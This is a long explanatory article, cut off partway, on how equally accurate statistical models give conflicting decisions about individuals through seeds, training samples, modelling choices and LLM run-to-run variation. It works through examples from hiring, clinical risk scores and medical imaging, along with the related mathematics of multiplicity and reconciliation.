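# Arbitrary model outputs and the people they exclude in medicine, education and hiring

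## What makes a model's output arbitrary, and when that harms someone

Employers, hospitals and schools use statistical models to score people when deciding which applicants to interview, which patients to enrol in extra care and which students are likely to fail. A model's output is arbitrary when it would have been different if the developers had made another choice that nobody had reason to reject. The choice can be as small as the number that starts a computer's random number generator.

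Suppose a woman applies for a job as an insurance clerk. The employer interviews everyone whose resume its model scores at 0.50 or higher. Hers scores 0.51, so she gets an interview. With a different random seed, the same software and records would have produced an equally accurate model that scored the same resume 0.48, and she would have been rejected.

To train the model, the employer collects records of past applicants and an outcome for each, such as whether a recruiter invited them. A program then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) in small steps until the model reproduces those outcomes as well as possible. The trained model gives a new resume a score, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the probability of the good outcome, and a threshold converts the score into a decision. The random seed starts the generator that makes every random draw during training. In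 a neural network, those draws set the parameters' starting values and, usually, the order in which the program works through the records, so two seeds produce two slightly different models. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same set-up as an illustration, in which somebody has to pick a seed before training a neural network on a file of resumes to predict whom to interview.

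A change in score can flip a decision only if it is at least as large as the distance between the score and the cut-off. Zhang and Chu (2026), in *Same Model, Different People*, write this condition as |*s* − *t*| ≤ |δ|, where *s* is the score, *t* the cut-off and δ the change in the score. The clerk was 0.01 above the cut-off and the other seed lowered her score by 0.03, so she fell below it. The same change would have moved an applicant at 0.90 to 0.87, and she would have kept her interview. Small changes can therefore alter decisions only for people near the cut-off. But retraining can move an applicant with few similar cases in the records from 0.8 to 0.3, and then distance from the cut-off gives little protection.

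Many employers have no fixed cut-off and interview the top five applicants. An applicant can then lose her place because someone else's score changed, even if hers did not. For this reason, *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), a test of systems that grade CVs, measures the stability of scores, labels and the five-person shortlist separately.

### Wrong, biased or arbitrary

A rejected applicant might complain that the decision was wrong because she would have done the job well. Checking this requires comparing the decision with later job performance, which an employer can seldom observe for people it rejected. She might instead complain that the model is biased against a group she belongs to. Checking that requires comparing rates between groups, such as how often the model rejects women and men, or capable women and capable men. Researchers call equality of such rates group fairness. If she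 complains that the decision was arbitrary, checking it requires comparing the output she got with those she would have got from another seed, another equally accurate model or a second run.

Arbitrariness, error and bias can occur separately. A model that marks down everyone with a career gap, under every seed, may be wrong about many of them and biased against mothers even though its outputs never vary. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, point out that a collection of models can agree perfectly about a person and all be wrong. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, treat a changed decision as instability rather than error, because the new decision may correct the old one. The clerk may well have deserved the interview that a lucky seed gave her. When two equally accurate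 models make opposite yes-or-no predictions about the same person, one of them must be wrong, but their accuracy doesn't show which.

An audit can also go wrong by confusing bias with arbitrariness. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) examines software that assigns remedies to consumer complaints and distinguishes two problems. One is a systematic gap between writing styles associated with age, education or income. The other is instability, where the decision for one person changes when the complaint is reworded, the answer options are reordered or the scoring is repeated. An auditor who collects only one output per person can mistake this instability for a gap between groups.

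In an older sense of the word, a decision is arbitrary if it lacks a good reason, even if it is made consistently. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this from inconsistency in their textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, giving the example of a coach who always picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. The clerk's case is one of inconsistency, but the inconsistency is hidden because the employer trains one model and never sees what other models would have done.

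The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman use "arbitrary" to mean lacking a reason. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they conclude that the complaint of arbitrariness is best understood as the charge that a screening tool serves the decision-maker's aims less well than it could. By that definition, the clerk who loses her interview because of a random seed has no such complaint, since either model would have served the employer equally well. The fact that her result depended on the seed does not settle the moral question of whether she was wronged.

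### Where the variation comes from

The clerk's trouble began with the choice of one model among several equally good ones, meaning models whose overall accuracies are too close for the difference to be useful. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) gives accuracies of 97.8989 and 97.8990 as an example. Every decision a developer makes after settling what to predict, such as which facts about a person to include, which past records to train on, what type of model to use and which random numbers to start from, leaves other, equally accurate models unconsidered. The literature calls the whole collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting and equally plausible accounts of one event. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give conflicting predictions for the same person. Its simplest measure,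 ambiguity, is the share of people about whom at least two of the models disagree.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with two people and 100 models, each fit to a different sample of the same records on reoffending. All 100 models make the same prediction about one person but split on the other, so whoever picks a model to deploy also unknowingly picks the second person's prediction. Cooper's later dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), compares such a prediction to a coin flip whose result depends on the seed.

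*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of the field, calls a developer's choice intentional when the developer understands its effect and wants it, conventional when the developer follows habit or convenience, and arbitrary when nobody can tell its effect before training, as with a seed. Most real choices mix these. Black and colleagues also distinguish arbitrary choices, which nobody considered, from random ones, which somebody deliberately left to chance, as in a lottery for public housing among equally needy families. An employer who let a default seed sort borderline applicants would be doing much the same thing as one who held an open lottery among them, but without having decided to choose at random.

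A second run of the same model on the same input can also give a different output. A trained conventional model gives the same resume practically the same score every time, apart from the small rounding differences between processors and numerical settings that Zhang and Chu study. Large language models, which generate text and can also grade resumes, produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They normally pick each token at random, weighted by probability, so a resume can get a different grade on a second reading. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, which should make the answers identical, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that answers from commercial services still vary.

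*The Token Not Taken* (2026) traces much of this remaining variation to servers processing many customers' requests together in batches. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and occasionally makes a different token the most probable one. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this. An applicant's grade can therefore depend on who else was using the service at that moment. Such differences, when the model and the input stay the same, are called run-to-run variation. A slower change can look the same from outside. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a provider may replace the model without changing the product name, so a person who applies in March and again in May may face two different models.

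The remaining source of arbitrariness is irrelevant presentation. Chen and Xiao create fictional candidates with fixed skills and experience, then write each resume in several versions: as bullet points, in wordier form, as paragraphs, in the smoother prose of an AI writing tool, and with the scrambled layout left by faulty text extraction. They remove any version that has gained or lost a relevant fact. If the decision still changes between versions, the document's form caused the change. The flip rate is the share of cases whose decision changes between versions or between runs.

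Deciding which features are irrelevant takes judgement. Clumsy prose is a fair reason to turn down an editor but a poor reason to turn down a welder. Before looking at any decision, Priest sorts the features of a complaint into delivery (vocabulary, grammar, politeness), which should not matter, structure, which matters only for procedure, and content, which should matter. Arbitrariness and bias are especially hard to separate when judging presentation, because the way people write varies with their schooling and income. A layout error caused by a file converter can affect anyone, but a penalty for plain grammar falls mostly on people with less education and is a bias if it is consistent.

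### From a varying output to an excluded person

In both the preprint of *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023) and the conference version, Long and colleagues write that arbitrariness in medicine, education and resume screening may cause "systemic harm to specific individuals" by excluding them from favourable outcomes. This tentative claim appears in the introduction and rests on earlier work, including that of Black and colleagues and of Creel and Hellman. Long and colleagues' own experiments measure how much models disagree about people, but they don't show that anyone lost a job or a treatment. The claim holds only if the output about a person varies for reasons unrelated to her, the variation affects the decision, and the same person is affected repeatedly.

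Variation in an output is the easiest of these to test, because a researcher needs only several models or several runs. But the variation may not change any decision, for example when a score varies between 0.80 and 0.90 and the cut-off is 0.50, or when a recruiter reads every resume and ignores the score. Zhang and Chu note that health systems use risk scores to pick patients for care-management programmes, sometimes automatically and sometimes by referring the patient to a clinician, and a clinician can enrol someone the score left out. Designers can also stop the variation before it affects a decision. They can combine several models into an ensemble, by averaging their scores or taking a vote, or build in abstention, so that the system passes doubtful cases to a person instead of deciding them.

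An arbitrary rejection becomes exclusion when it is repeated everywhere a person applies. Suppose that a borderline applicant has an even chance with each of five employers. If every employer trains its own model and the five results are independent, the chance that all five reject her is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. If all five buy the same trained model and use the same cut-off, a single random seed determines all five results, and the chance that all five reject her is 50 per cent. Rejection by every screener a person applies to is called systemic rejection, and reliance by many decision-makers on the same or very similar models is called algorithmic monoculture. The 3 per cent is the independence baseline, the rate one would expect if each screener decided on its own. Systemic rejection does not prove arbitrariness, because an applicant without the licence that a job requires will also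 be rejected everywhere, for a good reason.

Some sources of variation repeat more readily than others. Once a model is chosen, its arbitrary results carry over to everyone who relies on it. When outputs vary from run to run, a borderline person gets another chance with each application, though any one result may still be unfair. A badly extracted resume falls in between, because the applicant sends the same file to every employer, and how often it hurts her depends on how many of them use software that misreads it.

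In medicine and education, a model may exclude the same person repeatedly over time rather than across many institutions. Patients usually rely on one hospital system, and students usually attend one school. If the institution keeps the same model for years, a patient who scores just below the cutoff for extra support may do so at every review, unless her condition changes enough to move the score.

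Group fairness measures cannot show any of this, because they add up a model's decisions over a group, and the total stays the same when one member loses an interview and another gains it. They also describe one output from one decision-maker at a time, so they leave out the result another random seed would have given and a person's rejections by other decision-makers.

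## Mathematical results on models that agree on average and disagree about a person

To measure how often models disagree about a person, a researcher first has to decide which models count as equally good. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, start from the most accurate model of a given type, *h*₀. They admit every other model *h* of that type whose error rate on the records, *L*(*h*), is higher by at most a small tolerance ε:

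*R* = {*h* : *L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*₀) + ε}

The tolerance is usually above zero because a model that does slightly worse on past records may do slightly better on new people. Long and colleagues use a version that a developer can build directly by retraining a model *m* times with different random seeds and keeping the models whose average error stays below a limit.

Ambiguity, the share of people about whom at least two of these models disagree, then has a simple formula. For *n* people, with *x*ᵢ standing for the facts about person *i*,

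ambiguity = (1/*n*) × (number of people *i* for whom some *h* and *h*′ in *R* give *h*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *h*′(*x*ᵢ))

This formula uses only the final yes-or-no decisions. For the scores behind them, Long and colleagues compute each person's standard deviation across the *m* models:

σᵢ = √[ Σⱼ (*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) − mean score of person *i*)² / (*m* − 1) ]

Here *f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ) is the score that model *j* gives person *i*.

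Suppose five people apply for the clerk's job, and the employer could use any of four models, each with a cut-off of 0.50. The second column of the table shows whether each applicant would do the job well, which a real employer would not know in advance.

| Applicant | Would do the job well | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Models that accept | Score deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
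| Ana | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Ben | yes | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Carla | no | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Dan | no | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Eva | no | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.01 |

Each model is wrong about one of the five people, so all four are 80 per cent accurate. Models 2 and 4 wrongly reject Ben, model 1 wrongly accepts Carla, and model 3 wrongly accepts Dan. Three of the five people get conflicting decisions, so ambiguity is 60 per cent.

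Ben's four scores differ from their mean of 0.50 by 0.01, −0.02, 0.02 and −0.01. The squares of these differences add up to 0.001, and dividing by 3 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.018. Ana's is about eleven times as large, yet every model accepts her because none of her scores falls below the cut-off. The standard deviation of a person's scores is therefore not enough to tell whether the decision about them is arbitrary.

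Ambiguity also has a weakness, because it counts one dissenting model as much as an even split. Cooper and colleagues avoid this with self-consistency, the probability that two models picked at random agree about a person. Four models make six pairs. Four of the pairs split over Ben, three over Carla and three over Dan, so self-consistency is 33 per cent for Ben, 50 per cent for Carla and Dan, and 100 per cent for Ana and Eva. On average, a pair disagrees on 33 per cent of the applicants.

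### Why error leaves room for disagreement

When two models give a person conflicting yes-or-no decisions, one of them must be wrong. Two models that each err on 20 per cent of people can therefore disagree about at most 40 per cent. They reach that limit if they never make the same mistake, and they never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes. In the table, models 1 and 3 disagree about two applicants in five, and models 2 and 4 about none. Marx and colleagues prove the general limit: a competing model can change at most 2*L*(*h*₀) + ε of the best model's decisions. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical images, describes error as providing the "space" for disagreement.

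In practice, disagreement often falls near the middle of that range. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to classify images, using the same data but different random seeds. On one standard set of images, networks that differed only in their starting values misclassified 33.7 per cent of the test images and disagreed with each other on 30.7 per cent. The researchers had expected two networks trained on the same data to agree almost always.

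Jiang and colleagues also prove that the rate at which two models disagree equals the rate at which one model makes mistakes, provided that the share of models accepting an applicant matches the share of such applicants who would do the job well. Suppose that 80 per cent of the possible models accept each applicant in a group, and that 80 per cent of the group would do the job well. Two models picked at random disagree about one of these applicants if one accepts and the other rejects, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. One model picked at random makes a mistake if it rejects a good applicant or accepts a bad one, which has the same probability. For any share *q*, both rates are 2*q*(1 − *q*), so they are also equal across all the applicants together.

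The condition is calibration, which means that among people whom a share *q* of the models accept, a share *q* must do well. Calibration fails when models make the same mistakes. If every model rejects a group of applicants and a third of them would have done well, the models are wrong about that third without disagreeing. Low disagreement is therefore reassuring only if accuracy is also high.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration gets worse as the models disagree more, which is when the result would be most useful. Checking calibration for a new population also requires knowing people's outcomes, which the method was meant to avoid. Jiang and colleagues concede the second point. They also limit the result to averages, since disagreement on many individual cases is well above or below the error rate. The equality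 is best used as a rule of thumb. If models err on 15 per cent of patients, a hospital should expect two of them to disagree about roughly 15 per cent, but it can't tell from this which patients those are.

### The worst case and why it is not a forecast

Two models with the same error rate can disagree about at most twice that share of people, but a larger set of models can give conflicting decisions to far more. Long and colleagues prove that *m* models, each with error rate ε, can have an ambiguity (the share of people who receive conflicting decisions) of min(100%, *m* × ε), even if each model is equally accurate for every group.

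Their proof constructs the models. Suppose 400 women and 600 men apply, and there are 20 models with 5 per cent error. Model 1 is wrong about the first 20 women and the first 30 men, model 2 is wrong about the next 20 women and the next 30 men, and so on. Each model is 95 per cent accurate for both women and men, so it perfectly satisfies the group fairness measure called overall accuracy equality. Across the 20 models, every applicant receives one wrong decision and 19 right ones, so ambiguity is 100 per cent.

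Ordinary models can also reach this limit. Marx and colleagues give an example of 100 people, each described by two yes-or-no facts, with 25 people for each combination of answers. The outcome is good when exactly one fact is true. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted facts and applies a cut-off, cannot reproduce that pattern. The four best linear classifiers each get a different combination wrong, so each has 25 per cent error and any two disagree about 50 people. Across all four, every one of the 100 people receives conflicting decisions.

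Still, Long and colleagues' formula gives the maximum possible ambiguity. Their construction reaches it by having someone who knows the right answers give each model different mistakes. Real models learn from the same or similar records and tend to be wrong about the same people, so their ambiguity is lower. Even ambiguity of 100 per cent is less alarming than it sounds. In the example with 20 models, a model picked at random has only a 5 per cent chance of being wrong about any given applicant, and a majority vote of all 20 would be right about everyone.

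*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) derives the lowest average agreement that a set of models can have, given its average error, and compares this worst case with real models. For the five applicants in the table, the formula gives a minimum of 60 per cent. The actual figure is 67 per cent because models 2 and 4 make the same mistake. For 78 models that each err on 35 per cent of cases, the minimum would be about 54 per cent.

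Singh and Castillo then built 78 models to predict reoffending among people released from Catalan prisons. The models gave quite different weights to the facts about a prisoner, but two picked at random made the same prediction for 91 per cent of people, far more than the minimum. All 78 agreed on nearly 70 per cent. The models mostly made mistakes about the same people, and their disagreements were concentrated near the cut-off. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that measured ambiguity levelled off at about 50 per cent as a wider tolerance admitted more models. Long and colleagues' limit would have kept rising with each added model.

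### How a fairness rule can turn one best model into two

A fairness requirement rules out some models, but it does not necessarily reduce arbitrariness. Long and colleagues give a simple counterexample. Each person has a single number *x*, and a model accepts everyone whose *x* is above a threshold. A threshold of 0 makes fewer mistakes than any other, so a developer who wants the most accurate model has only one choice.

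The developer now adds a fairness rule based on two gaps between groups, one in how often the model accepts people who should be accepted and the other in how often it accepts people who should be rejected. The average of the two gaps, which Long and colleagues call Mean EO, must not exceed 0.1. The best model has a threshold of 0 and a Mean EO of 0.15, so it breaks the rule. Among the thresholds that satisfy the rule, two tie for the fewest mistakes.

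A tie can arise if mistakes increase steadily as the threshold moves away from 0 in either direction, and the gap is small enough only at −0.4 or below and at 0.4 or above. The rule then excludes every threshold between −0.4 and 0.4, so those two are the best that remain. If they produce equally many mistakes, the accuracy and fairness figures give no reason to choose one over the other. Someone with *x* = 0.1 is accepted under the first and rejected under the second. Before the rule, 0 was the only best threshold, so her result did not depend on an arbitrary choice.

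The example proves that a fairness rule can create arbitrariness, but not that it usually does. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements, which included similar error rates across groups, may have ruled out many other models and so helped keep their 78 models in agreement. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in practice.

### Using a disagreement to find a mistake

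In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue that two equally accurate models can't keep disagreeing substantially if someone is willing to improve them. Their argument treats scores as probabilities. Nobody can observe the true probability that one applicant will do the job well, because she either does or doesn't, but anyone with enough records can observe how often members of a large group do well.

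Suppose two equally accurate models give scores more than 0.2 apart to 10 per cent of applicants. Some of these applicants score higher under model 1 and the rest score higher under model 2, so one of the two groups must contain at least 5 per cent of all applicants. Within that group, the models' average scores are more than 0.2 apart, so at least one average must be at least 0.1 away from the share of the group that does well. Comparing both averages with the group's recorded outcomes shows which model is off.

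To correct that model, Roth and colleagues shift its scores for everyone in the group by the same amount, so that the group's average score matches its average outcome. This lowers the model's squared error, the average squared difference between its scores and the outcomes (1 for good, 0 for bad). The reduction equals the group's share of all applicants times the square of the shift, here at least 0.05 × 0.1² = 0.0005. In general, if two models differ by more than ε for a share α of people, one correction lowers the squared error by at least αε²/8.

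They then compare the models again and repeat. Every correction lowers one model's squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end. When it does, the models differ by more than ε for less than a fraction α of people.

This seems to conflict with the many findings of equally good models that disagree. Roth and colleagues explain that the researchers searched within one type of model, such as linear classifiers, and that a corrected model may no longer belong to that type. Marx and colleagues' example of 100 people illustrates this.

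The classifier that accepts everyone for whom the first fact is true and the one that rejects them all disagree about these 50 people. Half of the 50 have good outcomes, so the procedure moves both classifiers' scores for them to 0.5. The classifiers then agree about all 100 people, and each one's squared error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.125, which no linear classifier could have achieved with yes-or-no predictions. But both give a score of 0.5 to 50 people whose outcomes the second fact would have determined. Repeating the procedure with the other two classifiers, one after the other, produces the right score for everyone.

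Roth and colleagues stress that the procedure guarantees that models agree, not that they are correct. If a forecaster gives every day a 50 per cent chance of rain, no one can tell from the outcomes alone whether that was each day's true chance or whether a fair coin settled each day's weather long ago. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) built a practical version of the procedure in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*. They point out that it can't correct a mistake that all the models share, because such a mistake causes no disagreement, and they add separate steps that compare each model with the outcomes of similar people.

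The procedure also needs records with known outcomes that neither model has learned from. The number required grows roughly in proportion to 1/(α³ε²), which is 25,000 for the example above, before constants and logarithmic factors. Roth and colleagues consider this a small amount because it does not grow with the complexity of the models. A national health insurer may well have enough records, but an employer that hires a few dozen clerks a year, and sees the job performance only of those it hired, does not.

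Even when the procedure succeeds, some people get conflicting scores. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, one of the 1 per cent of people about whom two reconciled models still differ. Kasey gains nothing from the models' agreement about everyone else. The researchers answer that such people are now few enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts, or to use whichever score is better for them.

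Small differences in score can also change decisions near a cut-off. Scores of 0.51 and 0.48 count as agreement if ε is 0.05, but only the first gets Ben an interview. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes an extension by Du and colleagues that makes the models agree on the best action for each person as well as on the scores.

These limits affect what counts as arbitrary, because the definition depends on whether anyone had reason to reject a choice. When two models disagree widely and outcome data are plentiful, Roth and colleagues' procedure gives a reason to reject at least one of them in its current form, but it often gives none for borderline applicants and small employers.

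### Ten employers, ten models or one

The measures so far concern one decision about each person. Neither ambiguity nor the score deviation reflects whether several employers use the same model, which affected the outcome in the earlier example of five employers.

Suppose a woman applies to ten employers, and half of all equally good models accept her, as half of the four models accept Ben. Each employer interviews everyone above a fixed cut-off. If each employer independently picks its own model at random, the chance that all ten reject her is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. With five employers, it is about 3 per cent. If all the employers use the same randomly chosen model, the chance is 50 per cent, however many employers there are.

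She gets five acceptances on average in both cases. With separate models, she has an 89 per cent chance of between three and seven acceptances. With a shared model, she gets either ten or none. Among 1,000 applicants in her position, about one would get no interview with separate models, compared with an average of 500 with a shared model.

Partial sharing falls in between. Suppose half of the possible models would reject an applicant. If five employers buy the same model and the other five train their own, there are six independent picks, and the chance of ten rejections is about 1.6 per cent. If two vendors supply five employers each, it is 25 per cent. The effect also depends on how many of the models would reject the applicant. Someone whom only 5 per cent of them reject has a 5 per cent chance of ten rejections under a shared model and practically none with separate models. If 90 per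 cent reject the applicant, the chances are 90 per cent and 35 per cent.

Employers rarely choose models independently, even if each trains its own. Ganesh and colleagues argue that developers who follow the same habits, such as using popular models and settings without testing alternatives, end up with models that behave alike. For ten employers with ten models, the true figure may therefore be higher than 0.1 per cent and closer to the figure for a shared model.

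The calculation also assumes the cut-offs are fixed, so an employer can accept one more applicant without turning another away. If the number of places is fixed instead, raising one applicant's chance of acceptance lowers someone else's.

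## Experiments that retrain the same model on patients and students

Mathematicians can prove limits on how often equally good models disagree about a person, but researchers need experiments to measure how often the models actually disagree. They train many versions of one model on real records, changing one thing between versions, and count the people whose result changes.

How to interpret the number of people whose results change depends on what the experiment varied. Differences caused only by the random seed are arbitrary, and so, for the most part, are those caused by the sample of past cases, since a hospital seldom chooses whom it treats. Differences caused by a modelling decision, such as which facts about a patient to include, are harder to judge, because one option may be better than another.

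### Fifty readings of the same scan

Lockfisch and colleagues changed only the seed. They used five collections of medical images (abdominal CT scans, pictures of blood cells, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and chest X-rays) and four standard neural network designs, or architectures, already trained to recognise everyday photographs. In each network, they replaced the last layer, which converts the network's internal measurements into a diagnosis, with random numbers, and then trained the whole network on the medical images. They did this 50 times for each combination of collection and architecture and kept everything else fixed, including the type of graphics processor. This gave them 1,000 models, and they trained another 500 to compare small networks with large ones.

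The researchers treated two models as equally good if their confidence intervals overlapped. A model's confidence interval is the range of true accuracies consistent with its results on the test images. By this standard, 998 of the 1,000 models were indistinguishable from the best model in their group. Accuracy on the validation images, which developers use to choose between versions, also poorly predicted accuracy on the test images, so a developer who deployed the version with the best validation result would have been choosing more or less at random.

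The share of images with unstable diagnoses ranged from 1.2 per cent, for one architecture on blood cells, to 50 per cent, for another on breast ultrasounds. An image counts as unstable if even one of the 50 models differs from the rest, so this share is a measure of ambiguity and has the same weakness. Two models picked at random disagreed on only 11 per cent of the same breast images. If the disagreement were spread evenly over the unstable images, about six of the 50 models would differ from the rest on each. The 11 per cent is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to know how many patients would get a different diagnosis if it retrained its model.

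The breast models misclassified 11.5 per cent of the images on average, so they closely follow the rule of thumb that two models disagree about as often as one of them errs. The rule fails on the chest X-rays. Even the best X-ray models misclassified more than 16 per cent of cases, but any two models disagreed on only 3 or 4 per cent, because they made mostly the same mistakes.

The overlap test is lenient, particularly on small collections. On the 156 breast images in the test set, the best model of one architecture had an error rate of about 9.6 per cent, and the test would have counted any model with an error rate below 21.8 per cent as equivalent to it. Lockfisch and colleagues also tried McNemar's test, which compares two models on the same images and counts how often one is right where the other is wrong. It separates many more models. For one architecture on the CT scans, only 12 per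 cent of the other versions were indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. That comparison is harsh, since the best of 50 owes part of its lead to luck, and 67 per cent of the versions were indistinguishable from the one the researchers trained first. Some of the instability therefore comes from models that a developer with enough test images might have had reason to reject.

Lockfisch and colleagues also tested whether bigger networks disagree more. Black and colleagues had argued that they should, because a more flexible model can draw more intricate boundaries between cases. On breast ultrasounds and retinal scans, a network with 19.5 million parameters was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than one with 5.3 million, and the share of stable images rose by 13 and 10 points. On the other three collections, accuracy and the share of stable images barely changed, but some images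 switched between stable and unstable, including 5 per cent of the X-rays. A hospital that made this upgrade would see little difference in its accuracy figures, although some arbitrary results would have moved from one patient to another.

### Heart-disease scores and the statin threshold

Many medical models estimate a patient's risk of falling ill within some period, and doctors act when the risk passes a cut-off. In 2019, national guidance in England recommended using the QRISK2 score to decide whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The cut-off was a 10 per cent risk of heart disease or stroke within ten years.

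Pate, Emsley and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, rebuilt this score from the records of about 3.9 million patients and then changed it in steps. The first version used the same risk factors as QRISK2. Later versions added those introduced in its successor, QRISK3, such as migraine and steroid use, then other known risk factors such as anxiety and alcohol abuse, then the calendar year, and then the patient's region. In the last version, the researchers changed only how they filled gaps in a patient's record. The official calculator replaces a missing cholesterol or blood pressure reading with an average for people of the same age, sex and ethnicity, while the researchers estimated it from the rest of the record.

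Such a score is usually judged by the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher score falls ill sooner. For women, this was 0.86 for the first version and 0.87 for the last, so a developer would have had trouble telling the versions apart by this measure. But individual scores changed much more. Most women whom the first version scored between 9 and 10 per cent got scores between 4.4 and 16.3 per cent from the last.

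Pate and colleagues then extended the result to the whole of England. The first version put 6.65 million people at or above the statin cut-off, and the last would put 3.8 million of them, or 57 per cent, below it. The paper's abstract describes these people as becoming eligible, but by its own calculation they would lose their eligibility.

Most of the change has a reason, so the 3.8 million is not a count of arbitrary decisions. Heart disease and stroke became about 4 per cent less common each year from 1998 to 2015, the period of the records, and a model that ignores the calendar year gives a patient in 2016 the risk of an earlier time. Adjusting for the year alone moved 62 per cent of the women and 51 per cent of the men who had been above the cut-off to below it. All the changes together moved 64 and 52 per cent. A developer who knew about the decline had grounds to reject a model that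 left it out. Pate and colleagues are more cautious, because changes in how surgeries record illness, or the spread of statins, might explain part of the trend, though they found an even steeper decline among patients already taking statins.

Without the trend, the remaining differences are smaller and mostly affect people near the cut-off. Replacing the risk factors in QRISK2 with those in QRISK3 moved 4 per cent of the women above the cut-off below it, and 2 per cent of the men. Among women whose predicted risk had been between 10 and 11 per cent with the QRISK2 factors, 43 per cent moved below the cut-off. Their eligibility for a statin depended heavily on which of two reasonable lists of risk factors the developers had used.

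### How a score depends on who else was in the records

A model also depends on which past patients it learned from. *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods* (Riley and Collins, 2023) describes a way to measure this without collecting new data, using a technique called bootstrapping. The developer draws a new sample of the same size from the original records, returning each patient to the pool after every draw, so that some patients appear more than once and others not at all. The developer then builds a new model from this sample by exactly the original method, uses it to score every original patient, and repeats the procedure at least 200 times.

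For decisions with a cut-off, Riley and Collins propose a classification instability index, which is the share of the rebuilt models that put a given patient on the other side of the cut-off from the original model.

In an invented example, the original model scores a patient at 11 per cent, just above a statin cut-off of 10 per cent. Of 200 rebuilt models, 70 score her below 10 per cent, so her index is 35 per cent. If the developers had used another group of past patients from the same population, she would have had roughly a 35 per cent chance of falling below the cut-off. Two rebuilt models picked at random would put her on opposite sides of the cut-off 46 per cent of the time. A patient scored at 30 per cent might have an index of 1 per cent, because only two of the 200 models score him below 10 per cent.

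Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, applied the index to a model that estimated the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack from eight facts, including age, sex and blood pressure. They had records for 40,830 patients, of whom 2,851 had died. When they rebuilt the model using all the records, a patient whom the original model scored at 20 per cent got between 15 and 25 per cent from the rebuilt models. At a cut-off of 10 per cent, the index was small for everyone except patients very close to the cut-off. When they used a random 500 of the patients, 35 of whom had died, a patient scored at 20 per cent got anything from about 0 to 80 per cent from the rebuilt models, and some patients with that score had a 15 to 20 per cent chance of falling below the cut-off.

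Developers would not have seen the problem in the usual figures. The model built on 500 patients ranked patients slightly better than the full model did, scoring 0.82 against 0.80 on the standard measure, and nearly all of its rebuilt versions scored between 0.77 and 0.82.

Recommended minimum sample sizes don't make individual scores stable, because they are chosen to make averages accurate. In a simulation by Riley and Collins, 385 people were enough to estimate the average risk well, but scores for individuals still varied widely. Models built on 100 people gave one simulated patient, whose true risk was about 50 per cent, scores between 14 and 85 per cent. Software settings also affect how much scores vary. When Riley and Collins built a random forest (a collection of decision trees that pool their answers) from 752 heart-attack patients with the program's default settings, patients scored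 at 10 per cent got scores from 0 to 50 per cent from the rebuilt versions. Limiting each tree to three levels cut the average change in score from 4.7 percentage points to 1.9.

Bootstrapping can only resample patients from the original records, so if those records leave out some kind of patient, the rebuilt models are trained without them too.

Near a cut-off, the method of calculating a risk score from a model can change the decision. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who would choose a biopsy for prostate cancer if the risk were 5 per cent or more. The fitted formula gives 5.1 per cent, which points to a biopsy, but the average over the rebuilt models is 4.7 per cent, which does not. The researchers consider the average more accurate, but a patient who sees only the 5.1 per cent cannot know how close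 the decision was. Riley and colleagues recommend that developers of risk models always quantify this uncertainty, but leave doctors to judge when to discuss it with a patient.

### Fifteen ways to choose the best settings

Before training, developers have to choose settings such as how deep a decision tree may grow. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on some measure. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who falls ill above a random patient who doesn't.

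In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, Vereijken, Reps and colleagues (2026) asked how the choice of measure used to tune a model affects individual patients. They used the records of Dutch general practitioners to build models that predict dementia, lung cancer and, among patients with anaemia, colorectal cancer. For each illness, they tuned four types of model with 15 measures, which produced 180 models in total.

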